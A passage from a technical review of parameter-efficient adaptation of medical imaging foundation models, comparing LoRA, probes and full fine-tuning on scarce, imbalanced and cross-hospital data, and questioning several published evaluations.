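The last method, their own, attaches a scaling number to each of the adapter's components and penalises large values, so that training can switch off unneeded components. The best fixed rank varied from organ to organ, which helps explain why ordinary LoRA was so uneven. With ten scans it outperformed the frozen encoder on the right atrium, 0.78 to 0.67, but did worse on the left ventricle, 0.64 to 0.69. Adaptation mattered much less for organs the model had already been trained on, where every method averaged between 0.75 and 0.78, compared with 0.72 for the unadapted model.

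Differences of a few points can also be due to chance. *AdaptAD* (Lepcha, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of adapting one vision transformer to sort brain MRI scans into normal cognition, mild impairment and Alzheimer's dementia. It used scans from 597 people, about 405 of them for training in each round, with a fixed random seed. The score was the average of three AUCs, each for telling one stage from the other two. It was 0.704 with the pretrained model frozen, 0.739, 0.741 and 0.732 with LoRA at ranks 4, 8 and 16, and 0.720 with full fine-tuning. After correction for multiple comparisons, neither the frozen model nor full fine-tuning differed significantly from rank-8 LoRA, although the frozen model came close.

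Their final model, which averages three LoRA training runs, significantly beat a single fully fine-tuned model on the 421 people with complete data, by 0.745 to 0.708. They then tested both models once on 988 people from a different study, and each scored 0.780. If LoRA protects a model against distribution shift by preserving what it learned in pretraining, its lead should have grown on the outside data rather than disappeared.

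In the outside test, the final model ranked patients at least as well as before, but its probabilities were much less reliable. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 4.5 to 16.7 percentage points. A clinic that relied on those probabilities would probably have to recalibrate the model, even if it had no reason to retrain it.

### Outlining organs from ten cases

*A Few Cases Are All You Need* (Nagaraju, Abrahamsen and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the most encouraging results for adaptation with few labels. The researchers used rank-16 LoRA to fine-tune MedSAM3, a version of SAM for medical images, on one abdominal organ at a time with 1, 2, 5 or 10 outlined cases. The test scans came from AMOS22, a separate collection of 500 CT and 100 MRI scans from many centres and scanner makers, with outlines of 15 organs (Ji, Bai and colleagues, *AMOS*, 2022).

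Most of the benefit came from the first few cases. Going from one case to five raised the average Dice score by 10.6% on CT and 24.2% on MRI, and going from five to ten raised it by another 4.4% and 3.5%. With ten cases, the adapted MedSAM3 scored 0.71 on the pancreas in CT, compared with 0.39 for nnU-Net, a standard network trained from scratch. On the spleen in MRI, the scores were 0.85 and 0.11. This is good evidence that pretraining reduces the number of labelled images needed. The comparison did not include a fully fine-tuned MedSAM3, so it shows little about LoRA in particular.

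The study also compared the ten-case models with TotalSegmentator and MRSegmentator, two existing tools whose developers used more than a thousand labelled scans each. These are the Dice scores on CT:

| Organ | MedSAM3, unadapted | MedSAM3 with LoRA, 10 cases | TotalSegmentator | MRSegmentator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 0.545 | 0.928 | 0.951 | 0.959 |
| Kidneys | 0.242 | 0.898 | 0.903 | 0.925 |
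| Spleen | 0.249 | 0.898 | 0.924 | 0.952 |
| Pancreas | 0.084 | 0.711 | 0.624 | 0.811 |
| Gallbladder | 0.044 | 0.684 | 0.0003 | 0.0004 |

Nagaraju and colleagues present the gallbladder as their most notable result and attribute the existing tools' failure to differences between datasets, varying organ size and weak contrast. That explanation is hard to accept. *MRSegmentator* (2024), the paper that introduced the second tool, reports gallbladder scores of 0.80 on CT and 0.74 on MRI from the same AMOS22 collection. *MRISegmentator-Abdomen* (2024) reports 0.776 on AMOS22 for another tool. Even a tool that missed most gallbladders would average well above 0.0004 if it found a few.

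A near-zero score for two tools, on both types of scan, suggests a fault in the evaluation. For example, the software might have compared the reference outline of the gallbladder with the tools' outline of another structure. Nobody has confirmed such a mismatch, but the near-zero scores shouldn't count as evidence that adaptation works where existing tools fail. Against the published figures, the ten-case model is worse than the existing tools on the gallbladder, as it is on the liver, kidneys and spleen.

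The figure of ten also excludes the labels on 30 CT and 30 MRI validation cases, which the researchers used to choose the rank and the length of training. They chose these settings on three organs and reused them for the gallbladder and pancreas, so another hospital might be able to copy them without labelling 60 cases of its own. MedSAM3 had also already learned from large collections of medical images, so much of the labelling had been done beforehand. A hospital can't count on that earlier training to help as much with a disease missing from those collections.

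A change of imaging method doesn't always require new labels, at least for outlining normal organs. Models trained on ten CT cases did better on MRI than models trained on ten MRI cases for the spleen (0.900 against 0.845), pancreas and gallbladder. Transfer from MRI to CT worked less well.

The heart was harder to outline. Trained on ten CT cases from one centre, the model scored 0.909 on the left ventricle and 0.785 on the right when tested at another centre. The MRI version scored 0.820 and 0.637. The best entry in a heart-outlining competition, trained on 86 cases, scored at least 0.914 on all four tasks. The gap reflects both the smaller training set and the change of centre, so it doesn't show how many more cases the model would need.

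### Why a rare disease differs from a small sample

Images of ten gallbladders are easy to collect because almost everyone has a gallbladder, whereas a hospital with ten cases of a rare disease also has thousands of patients without it. Data are scarce when there are few cases, and imbalanced when cases make up a small share of the whole. A sample of ten sick and ten healthy people is scarce but balanced. With 1,000 sick and 99,000 healthy people, the sample is imbalanced, but there are plenty of cases to learn from. Data on rare diseases are usually both scarce and imbalanced.

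Suppose a hospital has 10 patients with a disease and 9,990 without it. A model that labels everyone healthy is right 99.9% of the time, and ordinary training pushes the model towards that answer because training minimises the average error. The usual remedy gives both classes the same total weight, so each sick patient counts as much as 999 healthy ones. Half of the training signal then comes from ten people. If eight of them were imaged on the same scanner, the model may learn to recognise images from that scanner instead of signs of the disease.

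The hospital could also balance the classes by discarding data from 9,980 of its healthy patients, but this removes most of the information about how much healthy people vary, and that variation causes false alarms. Some developers add synthetic cases, which balance the classes without adding data from any new patients.

Balancing also changes what the output means. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy people gives a patient a 90% chance of disease, or odds of 9 to 1. If one person in 1,000 in the population is ill, correcting for prevalence multiplies those odds by 1/999, which lowers the chance to about 0.9%. An experiment that balances both the training and the test data will not reveal this problem.

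### The same X-rays with two sets of labels

*Benchmarking Foundation Models and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Prognosis Prediction in Medical Imaging* (2025) includes two tasks that are useful to compare because they use the same 1,585 chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients. One task is to predict whether the illness was severe, as it was for 47% of patients, and the other is to predict whether the patient died, as 16% did. The researchers weighted the classes equally in training and tested each model on a hospital left out of the training data.

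They measured performance by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. These are the results for four of their eleven networks, with LoRA at rank 4:

| Network | Severity: LoRA | Severity: linear probe | Severity: full fine-tuning | Death: LoRA | Death: linear probe | Death: full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
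| PubMedCLIP | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| BioMedCLIP | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| DINOv2-Small | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

LoRA did far worse at predicting death with three of these networks. Part of the fall in MCC comes from the smaller share of positive patients. A model with 70% sensitivity and 70% specificity has an MCC of about 0.40 when 47% of patients are positive and 0.30 when 16% are. That difference is too small to explain a fall to 0.03. The X-rays must have contained enough information to do better, since full fine-tuning of PubMedCLIP still reached 0.45.

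The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of imbalance, however, because death and severe illness are different outcomes. There were also 249 deaths compared with 746 severe cases, so positive cases were fewer in number as well as a smaller proportion of the data. DINOv2-Small didn't fit the pattern either, as LoRA did slightly better than full fine-tuning at predicting death. The results varied a lot between held-out hospitals, with a standard deviation of 0.27 for PubMedCLIP's score of 0.45.

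*Parameter-efficient Prompt Tuning of Vision Foundation Model With Adaptive Focal Loss* (2026) describes a similar weakness in screening for mild cognitive impairment, where impaired people were the minority. Prompt tuning detected the largest share of impaired people, while the larger of two LoRA versions detected the smallest share, 55%. That version's accuracy also varied most between runs. The prompt-tuned model had 1,152 more trainable weights than the simplest method tested, and the LoRA versions had at least 72,576 more than the prompt-tuned model.

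The COVID-19 researchers ranked BitFit above LoRA, but some of the scores behind that ranking look wrong. On 1,365 X-rays from New York, 13% of them from patients who died, ten of the eleven networks had an MCC of exactly 0.132 with BitFit, with no variation across five test sets. Different networks are unlikely to reach the same score by learning. They may all have made the same prediction for every patient, although the usual convention gives that an MCC of 0.

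The area under the precision-recall curve also suggests that BitFit learned very little there. A model that guesses scores roughly the share of positive cases, which is about 0.13 for these patients. BitFit scored between 0.13 and 0.20 with those ten networks, while linear probes on the same networks scored between about 0.35 and 0.45. This is the clearest sign in the study that a probe can work on imbalanced data where a more flexible method fails.

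PEFT did better on a larger New York dataset with 13,639 X-rays, and the researchers concluded that it needs enough data. But these images came from the same 1,365 patients, X-rayed repeatedly during their stay. The share of images from patients who died also rose, from 13% to 36%. A hospital can't tell from this whether it should find more patients, take more images of the ones it has, or balance the classes.

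Results were unstable on the smallest dataset, which had 99 X-rays, 28 of them from patients who went into intensive care. With DINOv2-Small, LoRA scored 0.77 at rank 4, 0.28 at rank 8 and 0.69 at rank 16. Nothing about the method explains why the score would fall so far at rank 8 and then recover at rank 16. Chance is a more likely reason, because each test set had only five or six positive cases.

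In separate few-shot tests, the researchers trained on 2 to 32 images per class and tested on the natural mix of patients. All methods did poorly, but linear probes were the steadiest. In Dutt and colleagues' experiments with more data, linear probes were usually among the worst. A probe can do little to improve on the pretrained model's features, but it is also less able to overfit when there are only a few dozen labels. The researchers left full fine-tuning out of the few-shot tests because they expected it to overfit, so the tests can't show that probes would have beaten it.

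### Rare cancers from a few slides

*Boosting Pathology Foundation Models via Few-shot Prompt-tuning for Rare Cancer Subtyping* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests a method called PathPT on real rare diseases. PathPT learns to distinguish cancer subtypes using 1, 5 or 10 microscope slides of each. The tests covered 56 rare subtypes and used four pretrained models that connect pathology images with text.

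A slide is too large to process at once, so software cuts it into tiles. The pathologist's label gives the cancer's subtype but not which tiles contain it. PathPT first uses the pretrained model, without further training, to classify each tile. It keeps a prediction as a training label only if the predicted class is normal tissue or the slide's known subtype. It then trains a set of numbers that replace most of the written prompt, and a small network that combines information across tiles. The pretrained image and text encoders stay frozen.

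For 30 subtypes of brain tumour, the best pretrained model had a balanced accuracy of about 0.41 without training and 0.68 after training with PathPT on ten slides per subtype. Balanced accuracy is the share of slides classified correctly in each subtype, averaged across subtypes. Random guessing would score about 0.03. But PathPT depended on a good pretrained model. With the other three, it did worse on these tumours than methods that learn directly from the slide labels, probably because the initial predictions for the tiles were poor.

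The results on childhood cancers were limited by a shortage of slides, which no training method can remove. The best balanced accuracy was 0.442 with one slide per subtype, 0.543 with five and 0.551 with ten. Several subtypes had no more than five slides for training, so He and colleagues reused some slides to reach ten. The small gain from five to ten therefore doesn't show that five patients are enough.

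Test data were just as limited. One subtype of liver cancer had only ten slides, which left about five for testing. With five test slides, one error lowers the sensitivity for that subtype by 20 percentage points and the balanced accuracy across the four liver subtypes by 5 points.

The study shows that pretrained models contain features that help to separate rare cancers, and that a few labels can be enough to use them. It doesn't show how well a model would find such cancers in routine work. The brain-tumour test included only subtypes with at least 30 slides, which excludes the rarest ones. Training used the same number of slides for each subtype. Every subtyping test slide showed one of the cancers on the list, whereas a pathologist also has to recognise when a slide shows something else.

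Balanced accuracy can also be high when most of the slides a model labels as a rare type are false alarms. The study's medulloblastoma collection has 197 slides of the classic type and 11 of a rare type called large cell/anaplastic. A model that recognised 90% of the rare slides and mistook 10% of the classic ones for the rare type would find about 10 rare slides and raise about 20 false alarms. Only a third of the slides it labelled as rare would be rare, but its balanced accuracy could still be about 0.9.

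### What common organs can stand in for

The organ studies simulate scarcity by drawing a few cases from a large collection. This is a sound way to measure how accuracy grows with the number of labels, because the researchers can use the same test set throughout and still have enough cases to measure the result. They can also draw several samples to see how much the choice of patients matters, whereas a hospital with ten cases of a rare disease has only one sample.

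The few labelled images available for a rare disease are seldom a random sample. The patients may have reached a specialist centre because their disease was advanced or easy to recognise, and milder cases may still be diagnosed as something else. A gallbladder is also in roughly the same place in almost everyone, whereas a rare disease can look different in each patient. And since nearly every test scan contains the organ, the test hardly measures how often a model would outline something that isn't there.

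None of the experiments above separates scarcity from imbalance. An experiment that did would train models on the same ten patients with a rare disease while increasing the number of patients without it from ten to 10,000, then test each model on a natural mix of patients, including some with diseases that look similar. The results would show whether the additional patients help the model avoid false alarms or cause it to miss the disease, and whether LoRA, a probe or full fine-tuning handles the imbalance best.

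## Experiments on images from other hospitals and devices

Kutlusan and Li tested whether a model adapted once on images from one source still works on images from others. They trained separate models on 1,305 colonoscopy images of polyps, 479 breast ultrasound images and 2,075 photographs of skin lesions. They compared DINOv2 adapted with rank-32 LoRA against two networks trained from scratch, a plain U-Net and a residual U-Net, which adds shortcuts around its layers. They did not use the eight external test sets for training or for choosing settings.

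The adapted model had no advantage on new images from the training sources. The average Dice score for polyps was 0.880 with the plain U-Net and 0.878 with the adapted model. Both U-Nets scored slightly higher than the adapted model on breast images, but there were only 54 of these, and the researchers had also used them to decide when to stop training. However, the adapted model beat both U-Nets on all eight sets of images from other sources.

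| External test set | Images | DINOv2 with LoRA | Plain U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps: CVC-ColonDB | 380 | 0.769 | 0.738 |
| Polyps: ETIS | 196 | 0.698 | 0.632 |
| Polyps: CVC-T | 60 | 0.867 | 0.841 |
| Breast: BrEaST | 252 | 0.713 | 0.655 |
| Breast: BUS-UCLM | 260 | 0.705 | 0.632 |
| Skin: ISIC 2016 | 269 | 0.924 | 0.912 |
| Skin: ISIC 2017 | 172 | 0.872 | 0.834 |
| Skin: PH2 | 200 | 0.925 | 0.917 |

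When Kutlusan and Li repeated one training run with identical settings, a score changed by 0.013. The leads on ISIC 2016 and PH2 are smaller than this change, so they may be due to chance.

The adapted model still did much worse on images from a new hospital. Its score was 0.18 lower on ETIS than on polyp images from its training sources. The plain U-Net's score fell by 0.25, so adaptation removed only about a quarter of the drop. Some of the drop may not be due to the change of hospital, because the ETIS polyps could be harder to outline. But SAM-Mamba, a network designed for polyps, scored 0.848 on ETIS under the same protocol, so a better model can recover most of the loss without labels from the new hospital.

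With its encoder frozen, DINOv2 averaged 0.614 on the three external polyp sets, well below the plain U-Net's 0.737, so pretraining alone was not enough to match the U-Net. Fine-tuning DINOv2 with LoRA, using labels only from the original sources, raised its average to 0.778.

### Missed lesions

The adapted DINOv2 model marked nothing in 13 polyp images, while the plain U-Net marked a region in every image. The polyps that DINOv2 missed were mostly small. DINOv2 divides a 224-pixel image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches, so a polyp that fills 1% of the image covers only two or three patches. Kutlusan and Li suggest this as the cause but did not test it directly.

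However, a model can mark an area and still miss the polyp. On the external polyp sets, the adapted model scored below 0.1 on 48 images and the plain U-Net on 54. The U-Net's main weakness there was marking more healthy tissue as polyp.

Missed polyps became a serious problem when labels were scarce. After training on only 130 images, the adapted model marked nothing on 58 of the 380 images in CVC-ColonDB and 38 of the 196 in ETIS, or one in six overall. A residual U-Net trained on the same 130 images failed to mark anything on just one image. The adapted model's average Dice score on the external sets was still 0.19 higher, so a hospital that chose by average Dice would pick the model that misses more polyps.

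### How much data and how many weights

More training images helped the U-Nets catch up with the adapted model sooner on the training sources than on external sets. With 130 polyp images, the residual U-Net was 0.101 behind the adapted model on the training sources and 0.191 behind on external sets. With all 1,305, the gaps were 0.006 and 0.066. For breast ultrasound, 119 images were enough for it to match the adapted model on the training sources, but it was still 0.087 behind on external sets with all 479.

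Across image types, the number of images did not predict the size of the external gap, which was 0.013 with 518 skin images and 0.132 with 652 polyp images.

The amount of adaptation needed also depended on the kind of image. After 20 passes through the data, results stopped improving with higher LoRA ranks at rank 4 for skin images and rank 16 for breast images, but were still improving at rank 32 for polyp images. Doubling the training length removed most of the benefit of a higher rank on the external breast sets, so the low-rank versions had mainly needed more training. The benefit remained for polyps, where rank 32 beat rank 4 by 0.055 on CVC-ColonDB.

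BitFit, which has no rank to choose, showed a similar pattern. Allowing for run-to-run variation, it matched or beat rank-32 LoRA on seven of the eight external sets, and it was 0.049 behind on CVC-ColonDB. The comparison favours BitFit somewhat, because the researchers tuned BitFit's learning rate for each kind of image but not LoRA's.

These results are more consistent with Teuber and colleagues' finding that the best method varies between datasets than with Dutt and colleagues' emphasis on the amount of data. They don't settle the disagreement, because Kutlusan and Li tested different ranks at only one training-set size for each kind of image. In practice, a hospital can't safely copy the rank from a study of another disease.

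Kutlusan and Li also tried to predict difficulty without labels by measuring how far each test set lay from the training images in the pretrained encoder's feature space. CVC-T was the furthest of the polyp sets but the easiest. A hospital that monitors only how unusual its images look could therefore retrain a model unnecessarily or keep using one that performs poorly.

### Conclusions that changed with the settings

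On polyps, rank-32 LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning on all five test sets, averaged over three training runs, but it also marked more healthy tissue as polyp on the external sets. On the skin images from ISIC 2016, full fine-tuning beat rank-8 LoRA by 0.004, and rank-32 LoRA beat full fine-tuning by 0.003. Both differences were statistically significant, but neither would matter in a clinic. Either experiment alone, with three runs and a significance test, would have looked like evidence that one method is better.

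Another result changed when Kutlusan and Li corrected an error. They first found that LoRA preserved the encoder's pretrained features better in the early layers, but that analysis had used different ranks and sample sizes for polyps and skin. Once these matched, LoRA had moved the features further from their pretrained state than full fine-tuning had at every layer, probably because full fine-tuning had used very low learning rates in the early layers. So the explanation that feature-distortion theory would suggest for LoRA doing well elsewhere, that it stays close to the pretrained model, cannot be right here.

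In five of six searches, the settings chosen using images from the training source did worse on at least one external set than other settings did. But the losses Kutlusan and Li report were below 0.01, so a hospital without external images can still choose its settings reasonably well.

### Duplicates in the test sets

All 60 images in CVC-T also appear in CVC-ColonDB, pixel for pixel. A check for identical files misses this because the two collections store the images differently. Studies that follow the standard polyp protocol therefore count those images twice.

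In the breast ultrasound collection used for training, 212 of the 647 images with lesions belonged to groups of near-duplicates. Kutlusan and Li kept one image from each group and removed the other 114, because otherwise some images could have appeared in both the training and validation data. In the four groups they inspected, experts had outlined the same image twice, differently each time.

ISIC 2016 and 2017 come from the same archive as the skin training images, though the researchers removed the overlap. The other five external sources are independent, and on four of them the adapted model outperforms the plain U-Net by more than the run-to-run variation. Leaving out CVC-T did not change the rankings.

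### From skin lesions to breast scans

Adaptation can also make a model worse. In *When Adaptation Hurts*, Haralovic, Akkaraju and colleagues (2026) adapted MedSAM on skin lesions and tested it on other skin images, breast ultrasound and mammograms. MedSAM is a version of SAM trained on more than a million medical images, and it outlines the structure inside a box that the user draws. The table gives the average change in Dice score compared with the unadapted model.

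| What training changed | Skin, same source | Skin, PH2 | Breast ultrasound and mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA in encoder and decoder | +0.021 | +0.026 | −0.176 |
| LoRA in encoder only | −0.001 | −0.005 | −0.043 |
| Decoder only | −0.003 | −0.005 | −0.052 |
| Prompts at every encoder layer, plus decoder | −0.001 | −0.002 | −0.154 |
| Full fine-tuning | +0.007 | +0.008 | −0.018 |

Standard LoRA gained the most on skin images and lost the most on breast images. The loss came from changing both the organ and the type of imaging, and a hospital would have no reason to outline breast tumours with an adapter trained on skin lesions. Standard LoRA did best on PH2, which is the closest test to a change of clinic because it shows the same kind of lesion photographed at another institution.

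Haralovic and colleagues attribute the losses to drift in the decoder, the part of MedSAM that combines the image features with the box and draws the outline. They compared each layer's response to an image with the same layer's response in the unadapted model. On breast images, models whose decoder layers had changed less also lost less accuracy, with a correlation of about 0.73. For the encoder, the correlation was only 0.09. Restricting LoRA to the encoder also reduced the loss from 0.176 to 0.043, as would be expected if decoder drift were the cause.

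The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the last decoder layers produce the outline almost directly. A model that starts to draw bad outlines will therefore show changes there whatever the cause. Full fine-tuning also changed the decoder, yet it lost the least. Its learning rate was a tenth of the one used for LoRA, which may have protected it, as low rates did in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*. Haralovic and colleagues tested LoRA only at rank 8 and with one learning rate, so they can't separate the effect of the method from that of its settings.

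The scores also average over boxes of very different quality. The researchers enlarged some test boxes so much that their average area nearly quadrupled. Training with randomly enlarged boxes raised LoRA's gain on PH2 to 0.042 but increased its drop on breast images to 0.228.

In *FAN-LoRA*, Liu, Zhu and Shi (2026) found the opposite ranking when they adapted MedSAM on abdominal CT scans and tested it on MRI. LoRA raised the unadapted model's score on the liver, kidneys and spleen from 0.912 to 0.930, while full fine-tuning lowered it to 0.831. LoRA may have transferred well because the organs were the same in both types of scan. Liu and colleagues also trained for 100 passes over the data, compared with five for Haralovic and colleagues, so full fine-tuning had more opportunity to overfit.

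Their prostate results are closer to what a hospital faces when it changes scanners. They adapted MedSAM on one collection of MRI scans and tested it on another. The same LoRA adapter raised the score from 0.775 to 0.799 on scans from 1.5-tesla machines but lowered it from 0.782 to 0.767 on scans from 3-tesla machines. Full fine-tuning lowered the 3-tesla score to 0.753. In all of these tests the boxes came from the expert outlines, so the results don't show whether the model could locate the organ without them.

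### Losing earlier abilities

Liu and colleagues say that their method, which learns coarse and fine image detail separately, preserves performance on the source data. On the original CT scans, the unadapted model scored 0.840, LoRA 0.872, full fine-tuning 0.891 and their method 0.905. But they had just trained the models on scans from that collection, so these scores measure how well each method learned the task, not whether a model keeps an old ability after it learns something else.

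*Sparse Spectral LoRA* (2026) directly tests forgetting in a model that answers questions about medical images. When the model was trained with LoRA on an eye dataset and then on PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, its performance on the eye dataset fell by more than 50%. With a variant that divides the correction among several small expert modules, performance fell by about 5%.

A hospital can avoid this loss by keeping a separate adapter for each task, but avoiding it is harder if one model has to serve both an old scanner and a new one. After retraining the model on images from the new scanner, the hospital should test it again on images from the old one.

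### A separate adapter for each source

Poudel, Kunwor and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning for Domain-specific Gastrointestinal Disease Recognition*, propose a separate LoRA adapter for each source of images. One source was ordinary endoscopy images from a Norwegian and a Swedish hospital, and the other was images from a swallowed camera capsule used at the same Norwegian hospital. To show why a single model wouldn't be enough, they trained a network on each source and tested it on both. The networks were 86% and 99% accurate on their own source, but only 8% and 10% accurate on the other.

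They attribute this collapse to differences between the images, but the two sources also have different lists of labels. The endoscopy list has 20 classes and the capsule list has 11, with few in common. A network trained on the endoscopy images cannot output the label "ulcer", so it misclassifies every ulcer in the capsule images. The figures are therefore weak evidence about the effect of the device, and even weaker evidence about a change of hospital.

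The adapters scored 85.1% and 98.6% with 2.9 million trained weights in a network of about 89 million. The paper describes this as better than full fine-tuning, but its main comparison doesn't include a fully fine-tuned version of the same network. The smaller network from the cross-source test did slightly better than LoRA on both sources. Separate adapters also require labelled images from every source, and the software needs a way to select the right adapter for each image.

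### One adapter for several hospitals

The alternative is to train a single adapter by federated learning. Poudel, Kunwor and colleagues (2026), a team with the same lead author, tried this with BiomedCLIP in *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts*. BiomedCLIP learned to match images to text from 15 million figures and captions in biomedical papers. It scores an X-ray for a finding by how closely the image matches a sentence such as "Chest radiograph showing Pneumothorax".

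They also trained an adapter on each collection alone and tested it on the other three. These are the average AUCs for five findings common to all four collections:

| Training data | Tested on NIH (US) | Tested on CheXpert (US) | Tested on VinDr (Vietnam) | Tested on PadChest (Spain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unadapted) | 0.676 | 0.652 | 0.677 | 0.744 |
| NIH | 0.771 | 0.694 | 0.794 | 0.845 |
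| CheXpert | 0.642 | 0.636 | 0.613 | 0.580 |
| VinDr | 0.645 | 0.644 | 0.831 | 0.841 |
| PadChest | 0.722 | 0.673 | 0.812 | 0.887 |
| All four, sharing only adapters | 0.771 | 0.732 | 0.847 | 0.859 |
| All four, pooled images | 0.790 | 0.685 | 0.885 | 0.888 |

In the single-source rows, adapters trained on a hospital's own labels beat the best imported adapter by 0.049 on NIH, 0.019 on VinDr and 0.042 on PadChest. On CheXpert, the imported NIH adapter was better than the local one. The NIH and PadChest adapters also beat the unadapted model on every other collection, so a model adapted once can still be useful in another country.

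The CheXpert adapter performed worse than no adaptation on every dataset, including CheXpert itself, although it had the most training images (153,182). The researchers suspect that poor labels were the cause. The CheXpert labels contain known errors, and the researchers had also counted every uncertain finding as present.

In the shared version, each site trains the adapter for one pass over its own images and sends about one megabyte of weights to a server. The server averages the adapters from all four sites and sends the result back, and the process repeats five times. The mean AUC rose from 0.687 to 0.802, close to the 0.812 from training on the pooled images, though the pooled model had a different training schedule. Compared with the best single-source adapter for each collection, sharing raised the AUC on CheXpert and VinDr, made no difference on NIH, and lowered it by 0.028 on PadChest,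 a drop small enough to be due to chance.

The merged model's performance depends on how the server averages the adapters. Averaging LoRA's two matrices separately does not give the average of their products. Suppose two hospitals learn the same correction, +1, but one stores it as 1 × 1 and the other as −1 × −1. Averaging each factor gives 0 × 0, and the correction disappears. When the researchers merged the four single-source adapters by averaging each matrix separately, the mean AUC was 0.684, no better than the unadapted model. When they averaged the products and then found a close rank-8 approximation, it was 0.781.

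All four collections supplied labeled training images, more than 300,000 in total, and the researchers didn't test the shared adapter at a fifth hospital. They ran each experiment only once. On each collection's full list of findings, including rarer ones, the shared adapter's mean AUC was only 0.734. *Shift-Dependent Asymmetry* (2026) describes an intermediate approach for outlining tasks, in which hospitals share part of each adapter and keep the rest local. This might let a site like PadChest benefit from sharing without losing what its adapter learned from its own patients.

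### When a new site does need labels

*MedAdaptAgent* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how many labels it takes to repair an existing model at a new site. The software uses a language model to choose which adaptation methods to try, and replaces the original model only if the new one performs better on local data. Across ten transfers of a U-Net, the average Dice score rose from 0.483 to 0.502 with no labels, 0.694 with five labelled images and 0.774 with twenty.

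Most of this gain came from models that had failed badly. The score of one model for outlining structures in photographs of the retina rose from 0 to 0.657, and that of an abdominal model rose from 0.089 to 0.662. But the software kept the original prostate model, which scored 0.792, even with twenty labels available, and it also kept a heart model that scored 0.842 on MRI scanners with a different field strength. A change of hospital or scanner is therefore a reason to test a model, but not necessarily to retrain it.

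Retraining on very few labels can make a model worse. With one labelled image, a standard method that retrains the last part of the network lowered the score in seven of the ten transfers. With five labelled images, it lowered the score in only one transfer, and its average score of 0.737 was better than the software's own average.

Choosing between models is also risky with few labels. In image classification tests, almost all with 12 labels, the researchers compared two ways of deciding whether to replace the original model. Picking the highest-scoring candidate gave a worse model in 13 of 52 cases. Requiring clearer evidence of improvement reduced this to nine, still about one in six.

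The outlining results are probably somewhat optimistic because Gu and colleagues counted individual images or slices rather than patients, and slices from one patient could appear in both the labelled set and the test set. Twenty labelled slices may also come from far fewer than twenty patients.

### What public datasets leave out

Phuntsho and colleagues found that external tests are uncommon. The experiments above all used public collections, which differ from a hospital's daily work in ways that affect the results.

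Every test image in Kutlusan and Li's study contained a lesion, and they removed 133 normal images from the breast collection. As with the organ experiments, we can therefore learn little from the results about false alarms, which matter in colonoscopy because most of the footage shows healthy bowel.

Researchers also filter the data before using it. In the federated X-ray study, Poudel and colleagues kept only frontal images from CheXpert and frontal images of adults from PadChest. A hospital's archive also contains side views, images of children and images that a technician had to retake. A public collection doesn't change after release, so it can't show how well a model performs when a hospital updates its scanner's software or starts to treat patients differently.

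Testing a model on a different image collection usually changes the scanner, the patients, the labelers and the way images were selected at once. If the score falls by 0.18, a hospital can't tell how much it would fall if only the scanner changed. To measure the scanner's effect separately, researchers need images of the same patients or tissue from different machines.

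## The same tissue on different scanners

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue on glass slides, and a laboratory can scan one slide on several scanners without involving the patient again. If a model gives different answers for two scans of the same slide, the cause cannot be the patient, the disease or the way the hospital selected its cases. For this reason, *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, a 2026 paper on correcting scanner effects, favors repeat scans over comparisons between unrelated groups of patients. The correct diagnosis is also the same for both scans, so researchers can measure how often a model's answers disagree without knowing which answer is right.

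For *Multi-Scanner Canine Cutaneous Squamous Cell Carcinoma Histopathology Dataset* (2023), researchers scanned 44 samples of a skin cancer in dogs on five machines. They trained a separate tumour-outlining network on each machine's images and tested it on images from all five. The overlap between predicted and correct regions (their shared area divided by their combined area) reached 0.86 on the training scanner and was up to 0.38 lower on the others.

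Training on labelled images from every scanner may not close the performance gap between them. In *Mind the Gap* (2022), every network did worst on the same scanner, even though all had trained on images from it. That scanner's images may be less useful for finding tumours, and retraining cannot fix that.

### Ninety-one versions of the same tissue

In *Registered multi-device/staining histology image dataset for domain-agnostic machine learning models*, Ochi, Komura and colleagues (2024) varied the stain as well as the scanner. Each slide in their dataset, PLISM, carries small pieces of 46 types of human tissue. They stained 13 slides with different versions of haematoxylin and eosin, the standard purple and pink dyes, and scanned each on seven scanners, which gave 91 whole-slide images. They also photographed the tissue with smartphones, then used software to align the images. A later release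 divides each whole-slide image into the same 16,278 tiles, so every tile has 91 versions.

Images match exactly only when they show the same slice on different scanners. A slice of tissue can't take two different stains, so Ochi and colleagues used a neighbouring slice for each stain. Neighbouring slices have the same overall structure but not the same cells, and in the original alignment, matching points on them were typically 43 micrometres apart, which is several cell widths.

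PLISM also covers less variation than a reader might expect from the number 91. All the tissue came from one hospital in Tokyo, and four of the seven scanners came from one manufacturer. Two of the stains required about 24 hours in the purple dye. Ochi and colleagues consider this impractical in a clinic but included the two stains as extremes.

### How strongly models encode the hospital

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, tested whether the features that pathology foundation models compute for each tile reflect the tissue or the hospital that prepared it. Their benchmark, PathoROB, covers 28 classes of tissue from 34 medical centres. Its main measure is the robustness index:

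robustness index = SO ÷ (SO + OS)

To calculate the index, the researchers find the k tiles with the most similar features to each tile, leaving out tiles from the same physical sample. SO is the number of these neighbours that show the same class of tissue but come from another centre. OS is the number that show a different class but come from the same centre. Suppose that, of a tile's ten neighbours, three count towards SO, one counts towards OS, and six match the tile in both respects or in neither. The formula ignores those six, so the index is 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75. For the full index, the researchers add up the counts over all tiles before dividing. According to *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), they first find the k at which neighbours best predict the tissue class for each model, and then use the median of those values for every model.

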